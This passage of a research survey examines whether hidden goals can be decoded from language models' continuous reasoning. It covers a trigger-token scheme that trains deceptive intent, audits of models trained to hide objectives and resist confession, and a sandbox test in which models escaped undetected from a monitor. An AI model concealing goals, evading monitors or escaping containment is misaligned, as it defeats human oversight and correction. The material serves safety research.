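Ramjee's *Ulterior Motives* (2026) comes closest to decoding an intention from continuous thoughts. Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's staged method on social scenarios, each with a moral line of reasoning and an immoral one that considers deception. After an invented "arming" token, the training examples had immoral reasoning but usually a moral action. When an invented "release" token was also present, the action was immoral too. The release token alone changed nothing.

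The model learned this well, acting morally in 94.2% of test scenarios with neither token, 91.7% with only the arming token, and 12.4% with both.

Ramjee then trained a linear probe on each of the six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the release token. Ramjee also tested whether the same probe could distinguish prompts with only the arming token from prompts with neither. This second test matters more because the model acts morally in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

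| Thought | Both tokens or release only | Arming only or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

Ramjee interprets the decline in the last column as planning followed by suppression, in which the model forms a harmful intention early and then covers it with an acceptable answer.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects only traces of the arming token, which appears in just one set of prompts in each comparison. Such a probe would pass both tests, and its accuracy would fall as the trace faded. Ramjee chose the comparisons so that the probe could not rely on the release token, but it could still rely on the arming token. A useful control would be another invented token that the model had learned to ignore. If a probe detected that token equally easily, the 89.4% would be weak evidence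 of intent.

Even if the probe detects immoral reasoning, it doesn't reveal what the model is trying to achieve. It needed labelled examples of both kinds of reasoning, and its signal had nearly vanished by the sixth thought. Ramjee tested only detection, not whether editing the thoughts would change the model's actions.

### Asking a decoder in plain language

A probe can answer only the question built into its labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer open questions about hidden vectors from ordinary transformers. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a vector v to the oracle's own hidden vector h at each placeholder:

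$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This gives the added vector the same length as h, whatever layer it came from. The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt hidden from the oracle, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the vectors.

One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word was not in the prompts, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing them. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow secret instructions encoded in their prompts, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't signal uncertainty.

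For the train agent, the main risk is text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the text around a vector and answer from that text. Asked for the agent's goal, such an oracle would answer "the cheapest train" even if the agent favours Northway. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes another risk, that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, possibly including those an auditor is looking for.

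iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an attempt to build such a decoder for continuous thoughts. The author used a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B that solves grade-school math problems. The decoder learned to predict how deleting a step would affect the final answer, to predict the answer from the early thoughts, and to reconstruct the question from the thoughts and the answer.

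The decoder's replies were "mostly coherent but wrong". When the author asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder replied "72", the final answer. The author suspects that the decoder learned little besides the final answer because every training task involved it. The notes give no accuracy figures, and the author calls them quick and unpolished, so this early failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

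Getting training data is a more fundamental problem. To label a thought with its meaning, a researcher must already be able to interpret it. Karvonen and colleagues could make labels from the text their vectors came from, but a continuous thought has no such text. For models trained on written solutions, the author suggests using the written steps that the thoughts replaced as labels. This would teach the decoder what the thoughts were supposed to contain, and it wouldn't work for a model that never had written steps.

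### Moving a search without changing its destination

Another small project, which took about 20 hours, edited the thoughts of the two-layer Coconut model that Zhu and Hao had trained on graph puzzles. If each thought is a sum of the embeddings of the nodes reached so far, adding the embedding of an unreachable node should make the search continue from that node too.

The researcher built graphs in which a chain of unreachable nodes led to the wrong one of two candidate destinations, then added a node from the start of that chain to an early thought. In the example shown, the added node joined the search frontier, and the search spread from it towards the wrong destination. Adding the node at the same strength as the thought did not change the outcome, but replacing the whole thought with it did. Averaged over many graphs, strong additions made the wrong destination dominate the final thought,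 but even stronger ones had less effect.

This supports the idea that the model uses the frontier in its thoughts, which Zhu and Hao had not tested by intervention, but the evidence is rough. Results varied widely between graphs, and the researcher compared how strongly the two destinations appeared in the thoughts without checking the model's answers. Some node embeddings also overlapped, so adding one node partly added others. On graphs with five branches per node, the wrong destination could appear more strongly than the right one even without an edit.

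The edit also changed where the search was but left its goal unchanged. The thoughts in Zhu and Hao's construction don't contain the destination, so to edit the goal, a researcher would have to change the vector at the marker that holds the two candidates, then check that the same search now produced a different answer.

### Audits of ordinary transformers

Researchers have more practice at finding goals in ordinary transformers, because they can train a goal into a model and then ask someone else to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who describe the game in *AuditBench*, made such audits repeatable by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests or a wish to make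 users emotionally attached. Further training discouraged the models from confessing.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the tool.

| Extra tool | Success (%) | What the tool relies on |
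|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5 | Ordinary replies |
| Continuing raw text | 58.0 | Text the model writes outside the chat format |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2 | The model's memory of its training chats |
| Starting the reply for the model | 51.6 | Replies that continue a forced opening |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 | Hidden vectors, and pairs of honest and dishonest replies |

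None of these tools requires readable reasoning or a copy of the model's training data, so the successful ones would also work on a latent reasoner that still wrote text. But they infer a goal from what a model writes over many conversations, not from its state partway through a task.

They depend on traces that training leaves in the model's writing. Continuing raw text succeeded in over 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When models had learned from example chats and then went through the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A goal learned purely from rewards might leave even fewer of these traces.

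Tools that read hidden vectors helped only sometimes. On document-trained models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was milder, but lowered it when that training was stronger. They helped most when they pointed the agent towards a topic. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The agent then confirmed the behaviour by asking the model about AI policy.

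The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and applying them to continuous thoughts would bring further problems. The logit lens needs vectors that correspond to words, and a sparse autoencoder needs many example vectors and a way to label its features. An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, a requirement the decoder for CODI did not fully meet.

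These audits may also be easier than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that goals instilled by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than goals that develop gradually. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly says in a personal comment that auditors can usually find a goal someone designed into a model if the model is aware of it, but that this may be an easy version of the problem.

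### Without a written-language teacher

Forward chaining and similar methods have recovered many correct steps from Coconut and CODI. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent reasoners largely encode interpretable processes. They add that this may result from training on written solutions, and that the usual tools could fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

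Two papers give reason to expect this. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that latent states can encode noise or drift from the structure a model learned from language. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) says that most existing methods train latent tokens to imitate written ones, and proposes reinforcement learning to go beyond imitation.

The evidence described so far is mixed. CODI's thoughts became unreadable when the student never learned to write out steps, but its accuracy also fell. Ouro had no written step to match on each loop, and a lens could still find "Italy" in its states. However, its training also pushed those states towards words.

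In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, without written solutions, to train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason in continuous thoughts. The models feed back "soft tokens", which are the mixtures from Soft Thinking plus random noise. The noise makes a model produce different chains for the same problem, and training reinforces those that lead to correct answers. A correct answer earned 100 points, and a wrong one in the right format earned 10. This method made it practical to train with chains of hundreds of soft tokens, compared with six thoughts in Coconut.

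On math problems, the models trained with soft tokens did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens when they had one attempt at each problem, and better on average when they had 32. They did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, so what they had learned could evidently be expressed in words well enough to solve the problems.

That is mildly encouraging for readability, but it isn't a strong test. Without the noise, a soft token is a weighted list of words, which anyone running the model can print. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which also trains soft tokens by reinforcement learning, notes that they stay within the convex hull of the word embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. A continuous thought in Coconut can be any vector the last layer produces. Butt and colleagues also started from models that could already reason in writing, and their main results concern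 accuracy, diversity and robustness, not what a decoder could recover.

A better test would train two copies of a model to feed back unrestricted vectors, one with written solutions and one with rewards for answers alone. Researchers could then compare how often they recover a verified chain from each copy on problems that both solve. Comparing the copies at equal accuracy would avoid the problem with CODI's unreadable student.

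Reasoning can also be unreadable when it doesn't use continuous vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in newly invented tokens. The resulting sequences are up to 12 times shorter than written reasoning, with similar performance. Anyone can record these tokens, but there is no reference that lists what they mean.

### Keeping the reasoning in text

Because decoding is so uncertain, some researchers would rather keep reasoning in words. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning offers a chance to catch an intent to misbehave before a model acts on it. Their argument depends on developers not scoring the written steps directly. Reinforcement learning typically rewards the final result instead, so the steps may contain intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. They consider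 this monitoring imperfect and fragile, and ask developers to take it into account in design decisions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) applies this to the choice of architecture. Standard transformers can't reason through long sequences of steps without writing them down. The industry group recommends keeping that limitation, other things being equal, until interpretability offers similar insight, and says current methods "do not yet meet this bar".

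However, iter.ca suggests that latent reasoning might be harder to fake, because many models can control what their written reasoning shows, while a vector has no readable version to manipulate. That would help only with a good decoder, and the author still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse for safety.

Keeping the reasoning in text may also help monitoring less than it used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed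 problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

The institute's sandbox test shows that a monitor can miss escapes when it can't read a model's reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

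OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. It reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

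A model that writes out its reasoning may still do much of it in hidden vectors, which could also contain a goal. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report when a new method disproportionately improves a model's ability to reason without written steps, and to let outsiders review the evidence. It also suggests stress tests that try to train a model to reason in ways its written steps don't show.
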